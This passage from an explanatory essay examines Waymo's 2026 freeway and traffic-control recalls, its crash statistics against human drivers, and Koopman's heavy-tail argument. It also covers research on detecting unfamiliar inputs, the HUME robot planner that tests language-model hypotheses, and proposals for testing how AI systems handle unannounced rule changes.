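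Freeways caused more persistent trouble. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

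According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with new software.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that company documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway.

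California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's statement, which cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere, pointing out that nobody had been hurt and its cars had hit nothing. It filed another recall on 19 November, but had no remedy ready.

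Road works are among the most predictable hazards on a freeway, since highway authorities plan many of them in advance, and Waymo's engineers must have expected them. But the cars had driven much less on freeways than on city streets, and tens of millions of miles in cities had not prepared them for cones at freeway speed. Corbet's warning that insects from one season cannot represent another applies to roads too.

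### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, this time over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The defect was that a car might not stay stopped after obeying a signal to stop. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

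The two November recalls each seem to have covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, a figure Rivers takes from the recall documents. One news report listed in The Machine Record gave 3,871, but that was the number in June's construction-zone recall, so 4,488 is more likely to be right.

This failure resembles the one in Tempe. Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her, and Waymo's apparently did not retain an officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. A human driver would assume that the officer still wanted traffic to stop. Designers can easily list "officer signals stop" as a possibility without working out how long the signal should apply.

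Of these cases, only the towed pickup plausibly involved a situation that nobody at the company had imagined, and even there, engineers must have seen vehicles towed backwards. Defenders of learning from experience can fairly object that the rest are ordinary engineering defects, which would occur in software that used no probabilities. Critics can reasonably reply that listing "school bus" or "road works" is not enough if the model leaves out the details that determine what the car should do, and those details combine in far more ways than anyone can list. The recalls support this broader criticism much better than the idea that the main danger comes from things nobody has heard of.

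### Fewer crashes than human drivers

None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The evidence points strongly the other way.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares crashes per mile in all of Waymo's driverless driving up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same cities. The researchers took the human figures from police records and adjusted them for the areas where Waymo's cars drive and for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

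Later figures are similar or better. In late 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes as human drivers, again a reduction of about 92%. By September 2026, the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Rivers.

Insurance records offer a check that does not depend on police reports. In a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have had over that distance. Waymo's cars are newer than many human drivers' cars, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving the latest models.

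These comparisons have other weaknesses. Waymo took part in both studies, and it chooses where and when its cars drive, as it did after the flood. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the figures include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Still, errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to explain a reduction of nine-tenths. And an automated car that replaces a drunk driver still protects the people that driver would have hit.

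The evidence is weaker for deaths because they are so rare. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. If any deaths occurred, it would need to drive further. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a critic of the industry's safety claims, has argued that Waymo's good record on injuries does not yet establish that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

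Kusano and colleagues' comparison also ended ten months before passengers could ride on freeways, so it cannot show how safe the cars are there. And a crash rate is an average over past versions of the software. The school bus fault was harmless, but an update could introduce a dangerous one to more than 4,000 cars within days.

The recalls nevertheless give some support to Waymo's side. Neither the closed-lane incidents nor the cases in the school bus recall led to collisions, and the two cars that hit the pickup did little damage. The cars often seriously misjudged the situation without hitting anyone, perhaps because their sensors still detected nearby people and objects whatever the rest of the software predicted. Waymo gives this explanation for the school bus incidents. An incomplete model does much less harm when other parts of the system still work. But construction zones have workers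 on foot, and California's DMV could reasonably decide not to wait for an injury.

Some collisions involve hazards that were already known. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. This hazard was a known unknown, since any driver knows that children may run out near a school. NHTSA is investigating whether the car took enough care.

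### Koopman's long tail

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman argued that companies may never reach acceptable safety just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them, because too many surprises may remain after the common ones are gone. The outcome depends on whether the surprises come from a few fairly common kinds or a great many rare ones.

Suppose that surprises of kind i happen at a rate of λᵢ per mile, and that engineers permanently fix each kind the first time it occurs. After M miles, the chance that kind i has not yet occurred is e^(−λᵢM). The expected rate of surprises that are still to come is therefore:

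R(M) = Σ λᵢ × e^(−λᵢM)

Suppose one road network has 100 kinds of surprise, each happening once per million miles, and another has 100,000 kinds, each happening once per billion miles. On both networks, a new car meets a surprise about once every 10,000 miles, so the two would look the same in early testing. The table gives the share of that initial rate that remains after a period of driving and fixing.

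| Miles driven | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 100 million | Practically 0 | 90% |
| 1 billion | Practically 0 | 37% |

Driving 10 million miles is enough to use up the unforeseen on the first network but has hardly any effect on the second. By then the engineers will have fixed about 1,000 kinds of surprise on the second network and may feel they are making excellent progress, but 99,000 remain. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare kinds make up a large share of the total, as they do here. Real roads presumably have both common and rare kinds of surprise, so the car would improve quickly at first and then more slowly.

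The calculation optimistically assumes that every fix works and never creates a new fault. Neither assumption held in Waymo's recalls. Closed-lane incidents happened again after the June update, and a software release created the school bus fault.

In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. Good fixes often help with several kinds. When Uber's engineers made the software keep an object's earlier positions, they improved its predictions for people with bicycles, wheelchairs, shopping trolleys and anything else that was hard to label. A rule such as "slow down when something is in the way, whatever it is" might cover thousands of rare kinds at once. Koopman accepts that engineers should generalise in this way from what they observe, but he doubts that this will cover everything, so he also wants cars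 to recognise when they have met something new.

Waymo's crash statistics do not refute the argument, because they count crashes, not new kinds of failure. Most of the reduction in crashes could come from avoiding ordinary dangers such as drunk driving, impatient speeding and phone use. An automated car could be much safer than a human driver in ordinary traffic and still keep encountering situations it mishandles. But a heavy tail of rare situations would not make Waymo's cars unsafe, because human drivers encounter rare situations too, and the total harm is what matters to everyone else on the road.

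### Counting new kinds of failure

Supporters of learning from experience can justifiably claim that Waymo's cars have greatly reduced injuries in the cities and conditions where they have driven most, despite whatever the software still leaves out. That is a substantial achievement, but it does not show that driving experience has eliminated unforeseen situations, or that a safety record from city streets applies to freeways.

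Critics can fairly say that the software still failed in familiar situations after tens of millions of miles, and that corrections can fail or create new faults. But a list of recalls is not evidence that unforeseen failures will never run out. The number of cars in Waymo's recalls rose from 444 in 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026, so the company would have encountered more kinds of failure each year even if each car had fewer.

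The trend in the rate of new kinds of failure per million miles would show whether driving experience uses up the unforeseen. If engineers record every failure and sort the failures into kinds by a rule fixed in advance, they can estimate this rate by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven. This estimate is analogous to the Good–Turing formula.

If the number of new kinds of failure per mile falls more than tenfold each time the total distance grows tenfold, each such stretch of driving reveals fewer new kinds than the one before, and experience is using them up. If the rate only halves, each stretch reveals five times as many new kinds as the last, as Koopman would expect. Even then, the omissions might not matter much. If a new kind of failure appeared every ten million miles and one in a hundred killed somebody, the result would be one death per billion miles,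 less than a tenth of the rate for human drivers.

Recall reports cannot provide this count. A company may file one recall for eleven incidents, or none for a fault it corrects quietly, and the reports seldom state how many miles the affected software had driven. Waymo has the necessary records, including those of failures that hurt nobody. For the count to be convincing, Waymo would have to publish these records separately for city streets and freeways, and for each major software release, because a new setting or version can bring back kinds of failure that seemed to be gone based on the old totals.

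## Can a machine notice or supply what its model lacks?

Waymo's engineers could correct a fault only after somebody had noticed it and worked out what the software was missing. At the glass door, an engineer had to suggest "glass". If machines could do this themselves, an incomplete list of possibilities would matter much less.

Programs can now often flag an object that fits none of their categories, as long as its sensor readings are different enough. In 2026, a household robot filled gaps in its model with guesses from a language model and tested those guesses by acting. People disagree about whether such abilities extend to gaps that nobody has pointed out.

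### Why a classifier can be sure of a wrong answer

Suppose a program sorts photographs into aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It calculates a score s for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(cat) = e^s(cat) ÷ [e^s(aeroplane) + e^s(cat) + e^s(truck)]

As in Bayes' rule, the denominator is a sum over the list, so the three probabilities always add up to 1. A clear photograph of a cat might score 8 for "cat" and 0 for the other two, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.9993. A dog also has fur and ears but fits "cat" less well, so a photograph of one might score 4 for "cat" and 0 for the others. The probability of "cat" is still about 0.96, because a dog looks much more like a cat than like a truck or an aeroplane.

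Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a neural network on these three classes and then tested it on images of dogs. Its internal descriptions of cats and dogs overlapped heavily because its training had not required it to tell them apart. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. A standard method based on the network's internal descriptions scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

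Systems also commonly mistake familiar inputs for unknown ones. A photograph that shows several objects may leave a network unsure which label to choose, even though it has seen many such photographs. In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Terrance Boult and colleagues write that "uncertain is not unknown". They add that unknown things need not look uncertain to the system either. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Detectors that relied on the networks' uncertainty also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images, on average.

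### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

An anomaly score should be higher the less an input resembles the training data, and the program raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One simple score is the distance to the nearest training example. Another uses the largest raw score before softmax, where a low value suggests an anomaly. In the example, softmax gives high values to both the cat (0.9993) and the dog (0.96), but their raw scores, 8 and 4, are far apart.

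*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes a test with 80 known image classes and 20 new ones. The largest raw score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the largest probability. Two distance-based methods did no better than guessing.

Dietterich's explanation is that a network learns to detect parts of the objects it knows, and a new object activates fewer of these detectors. The network registers a lack of familiar parts but has no way to register strange ones. It would therefore accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, but might flag an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree as new. To check this, Dietterich and a colleague blurred the objects in photographs and recorded which detectors responded less. As expected, most of the raw score came from detectors that respond to something on the object.

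An obvious remedy is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". This class acts as a catch-all hypothesis whose likelihood is learned from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

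Another remedy measures uncertainty about the network's parameters. But that uncertainty shrinks as the network trains on more examples of the known classes, so in one test more data made detection worse.

Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained only on known classes to detect unknown ones is "fundamentally flawed". In practice, this seems too harsh, because an indirect measure can still be useful. They also found that detection improves, though slowly, with larger networks and broader training. With the largest network, even a detector that had seen examples of the new classes fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test.

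### A guarantee and its price

Engineers can easily set a threshold that limits false alarms, because they have plenty of familiar examples. Missed alarms are harder to limit, because engineers have no labelled examples of the unknown. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Dietterich's group, presents a way to limit them without such examples. The method requires a clean collection that contains only known kinds, and an unlabelled mixed collection in which a fraction α of the items are "aliens", meaning they belong to unknown kinds.

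Let F(x) be the share of items with an anomaly score of x or less. The mixed collection is a blend of known items and aliens, so:

F_mixed(x) = (1 − α) × F_known(x) + α × F_alien(x)

Rearranging gives the share that nobody can observe directly:

F_alien(x) = [F_mixed(x) − (1 − α) × F_known(x)] ÷ α

Suppose 10% of the mixed collection are aliens, and 90% of the known items and 81.5% of the mixed items score at or below some threshold. Then F_alien is (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ 0.1, or 0.05, so the threshold catches 95% of the aliens and wrongly flags 10% of the known items. If a small sampling error raised the mixed figure from 81.5% to 82%, the estimated share of missed aliens would double to 10%.

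The guarantee allows for such errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method misses at most a fraction q + ε of the aliens, where q is the target and ε an allowance for sampling error, provided that each collection contains more than n items:

n = ½ × ln[2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

With δ and ε both at 0.05, n is about 315,000 if 10% of the mixed items are aliens, and about 35 million if 1% are. In practice the method needs far fewer items. In one simulation with 10% aliens, 10,000 items in each collection and a target of 98%, it caught 97.5% of the aliens on average and wrongly flagged about 9% of the known items. On six standard data sets, with a target of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

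The guarantee holds only if someone knows an upper limit for α. Overestimating α by up to one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. Dietterich (2021) notes in *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the data do not in general determine α. His group's estimate is, with high probability, a lower limit, whereas the guarantee requires an upper limit.

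The guarantee also requires future aliens to come from the same source as those in the mixed collection. This assumption is reasonable for a survey of insects in one stream. But if a robot's designers set its threshold using curtains and tape as the aliens, the guarantee does not cover glass.

Even if the mixed collection included glass doors, the guarantee would be of little use to a robot with only a lidar. A closed glass door and an open doorway produce the same readings, so they get the same anomaly scores. To catch 95% of the glass doors, the robot would have to raise the alarm at 95% of the open doorways.

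### Insects again

Dietterich's original insect program had an error rate of about 20% on unfamiliar objects. Detection has improved a lot since then. In *CUBE*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on insects from Central America and gave each known species its own boundary. The network learned these boundaries using photographs of "auxiliary" species, which resembled known species but were not on its list. When the system also had data on where each photograph was taken, its average AUROC on unknown species was 0.984. A version without the auxiliary species scored between 0.929 and 0.967, so most of the system's ability to detect unknown species came from what it had learned about the known ones.

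Even detectors with figures this good can raise many false alarms. Suppose one insect in 100 is unknown, and a detector catches 95% of the unknown insects while wrongly flagging 5% of the known ones. Out of 10,000 insects, it flags 95 unknown and 495 known ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is only about 16%. When Tan and colleagues used images from a different source, Barro Colorado Island in Panama, AUROC was still 0.961, but precision averaged only 38.8% across thresholds. An entomologist can tolerate that because checking an image takes seconds, but false alarms are a bigger problem for a robot that stops in a busy corridor at each one.

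General-purpose models were much worse at this in 2025. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 of them to identify insects and to answer "Unknown" when unsure. Depending on the model, they correctly held back on 55% to 88% of images of little-known species. But the three that scored 88% named a species for at most 5% of the well-known insects, so they held back on nearly everything. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the well-known insects, more than any other model, and scored lowest on the little-known ones.

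### A robot that guesses what is missing

In 2021, Dietterich graded AI on the skills of organisations that rarely have accidents. It got an A for keeping track of a situation and a B for detecting anomalies, but a D for explaining them and an F for improvising a solution.

HUME, a system published in July 2026, attempts some of what received the F grade. It combines a language model, GPT-4.1, with a formal planner, which searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*). The planner's model consists of a map of rooms and furniture and rules for what each action requires and does.

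In one task, a robot in a real home had to bring a zero-sugar drink to a table. The map showed no drinks, so no plan could succeed. The language model generated two hypotheses, that there was a drink in the refrigerator and that it was sugar-free, and a test for each. The robot had to be at the open refrigerator to test the first and holding the drink to test the second. The planner assigned a penalty of 10 to each action that relied on an untested hypothesis and 1 to any other action, which favored plans that tested hypotheses early. The robot picked up a can from the refrigerator, examined it from four sides and found it was the ordinary version. The language model then suggested the kitchen island, where the robot found the right can.

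HUME can also guess what an action does. A humanoid robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds, but its model didn't include how much time each press of the "increase" button added. The system guessed ten seconds. When the display rose by only five, it corrected its model and set the right time.

Xiao and colleagues compared two planners, the formal one and GPT-4.1 itself, in three settings. In a simulated block world, the robot had to find out what unlabelled appliances did to the blocks. In simulated homes, it fetched objects such as "a wet teal cloth". In the real home, it attempted five tasks three times each. Each planner worked with no hypotheses, with hypotheses it treated as facts, or with hypotheses it tested.

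| Planner | Hypotheses | Block world | Simulated homes | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Formal | Treated as facts | 42% | 65% | 27% |
| Formal | Tested | 87% | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | Treated as facts | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tested | 69% | 57% | 87% |

The zeros mean little, because a formal planner cannot reach a goal involving things missing from its model. It is more useful to compare treating hypotheses as facts with testing them. In the real home, testing raised the formal planner's successes from 4 out of 15 to 14. Without testing, the robot would put away the first remote control it found, even if that remote lacked the red button the task specified.

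Testing can fail too. The system once mistook a fish burger for a chicken burger, and Xiao and colleagues point out that a poor grip can hide the front of the packet from the camera. The researchers also repeated failed movements until they worked and reset dropped objects by hand. The success rates therefore measure the planning, and a robot working without this help would do worse.

### New to whom?

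HUME starts guessing when its instructions mention something its model lacks. This is a serious limit, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The phrase "zero-sugar drink" identified exactly what kind of thing was missing. But when the owner tells the doorway robot to go through, its model already contains a doorway and a plan for crossing it, so nothing appears to be missing and the system has no reason to ask about glass.

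Xiao and colleagues hope that later versions will use failures to learn which concepts they lack. In the glass door example, that would mean learning from the crash. They also mention a test that could make the task impossible, in which a robot explores an unknown door and cannot reopen it from the other side.

Designers could instead have the robot consult a language model at every doorway, asking what might make a clear lidar reading misleading. Glass is a well-known problem for lidar, so the answer would probably include it. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a language model to propose possible states of a home and possible meanings of an instruction, which its planner then weighs by Bayes' rule. This is an easy and promising remedy for oversights, but the language model would also list mirrors, curtains, dirty lenses and much else, and the robot would need a prior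 and a likelihood for each. It could run out of time working through such a list, as Dennett's third robot did.

Everything HUME proposed in these tests was new to the planner but ordinary knowledge to people, and presumably to GPT-4.1. More generally, Dietterich said in a 2024 talk that with very large models, the world a system can represent becomes nearly the same as the world people know.

"Nearly" may be an overstatement for some of these models. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 models could match images to 560 unusual concepts. None recognised as much as 80% of the full set or 60% of a harder subset, and newer models were not always better. But the models dated from 2021 to 2025 and only matched pictures with words, so the results are weak evidence about the large assistants of late 2026.

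HUME's tasks could not show whether a trained model can propose something that nobody has conceived, because people had already conceived of everything in them. Training on human knowledge does not rule this out, since people also form new ideas by recombining old ones. For a robot in an office, though, an assistant that reliably recalled what people already know would prevent most of the accidents described so far, since glass doors, towed pickups and roadworks were all common knowledge.

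### Varying and filtering

Lehman and colleagues doubt that recalling more of what people know will be enough. They call the usual method "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect problems, add variations they can foresee, train one policy until it stops improving and then release it. Training rewards the policy for relying on whatever stayed constant, so harder training can make it more brittle when those things change. Their example is a self-driving policy trained only in the United States and then moved to Britain, a change human drivers manage with some discomfort.

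They contrast this with "diversify-and-filter", the method of biological evolution. Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, and those that can't cope with what happens next die out. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They spread rapidly and clogged water pipes, although they had not evolved for those lakes in particular. Species also create new situations for one another, so the conditions they must cope with keep changing.

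The method could work at the doorway even if nobody had thought of glass. Suppose 90 of a fleet's 100 robots drive on after three clear readings, while the other ten creep forward until their bumpers touch something. If every robot meets a glass door, 90 break and ten survive, and the owner copies the survivors' rule. Such variety would also have helped Waymo's fleet, in which a second car repeated the first one's mistake within minutes.

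But the filter works only on dangers that have already occurred. Suppose the building has no glass doors for the first year, and a robot loses 0.3 for the time it spends creeping. According to the robots' model, the creeping robots earn about 0.70 per doorway and the others 0.86. An owner who keeps the best performers will scrap the creeping robots before the first glass door is installed.

The mussels also make evolution look more reliable than it is, because species that died in the ballast tanks went unnoticed. Whole species can die out as evolution continues, but few robot owners could accept comparable losses. Robots can fail in simulation without real damage, but a simulated building contains glass only if somebody programs it. Lehman and colleagues hope to reduce this dependence on programmers with artificial worlds that keep generating new problems. They recommend combining both methods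 and do not claim that evolution's is always better.

### Games that do not state their rules

One way to test the gloomier view of anticipate-and-train is to give a trained system problems whose rules it has to work out for itself. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules by acting.

If a system trained in the usual way wins such games, that is good evidence that anticipate-and-train can prepare it for rules nobody taught it.

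Lehman and colleagues could fairly object that developers were still anticipating what their systems would face, since after the launch every developer knew what sort of game to prepare for. The objection is weaker when the system wins games that its developers have never seen.

Even a perfect score would be a weaker guide to how a system copes with unknown unknowns. A player who starts a game without being told the rules knows that they are missing, so "What does this button do?" is a known unknown, even if the answer is something the player has never seen. The robot facing the glass door has no such warning, because it already has an explanation that fits its readings. A game also has a solution that somebody has checked, and a mistake in it only loses points, whereas a mistake at the door could damage the robot.

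A harder test could start with games that a model already plays perfectly. After many rounds, someone would change a rule without announcing it, such as by making a familiar square fatal, and the player could not start again. People who had no part in training the model would choose the changes after its release. Some changes should come with a faint warning and others with none, to separate failures of attention from cases in which no player could have known. As with the museum robots, a second copy of the model would be given each rule change for comparison.

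Robots like HUME's could take a similar test in a real building, where their instructions mention only things already in their models but something outside those models blocks the way. In both tests, many rounds should contain no change. Otherwise a system that reported a change every time would get top marks, much as the models that answered "Unknown" to almost every insect did.
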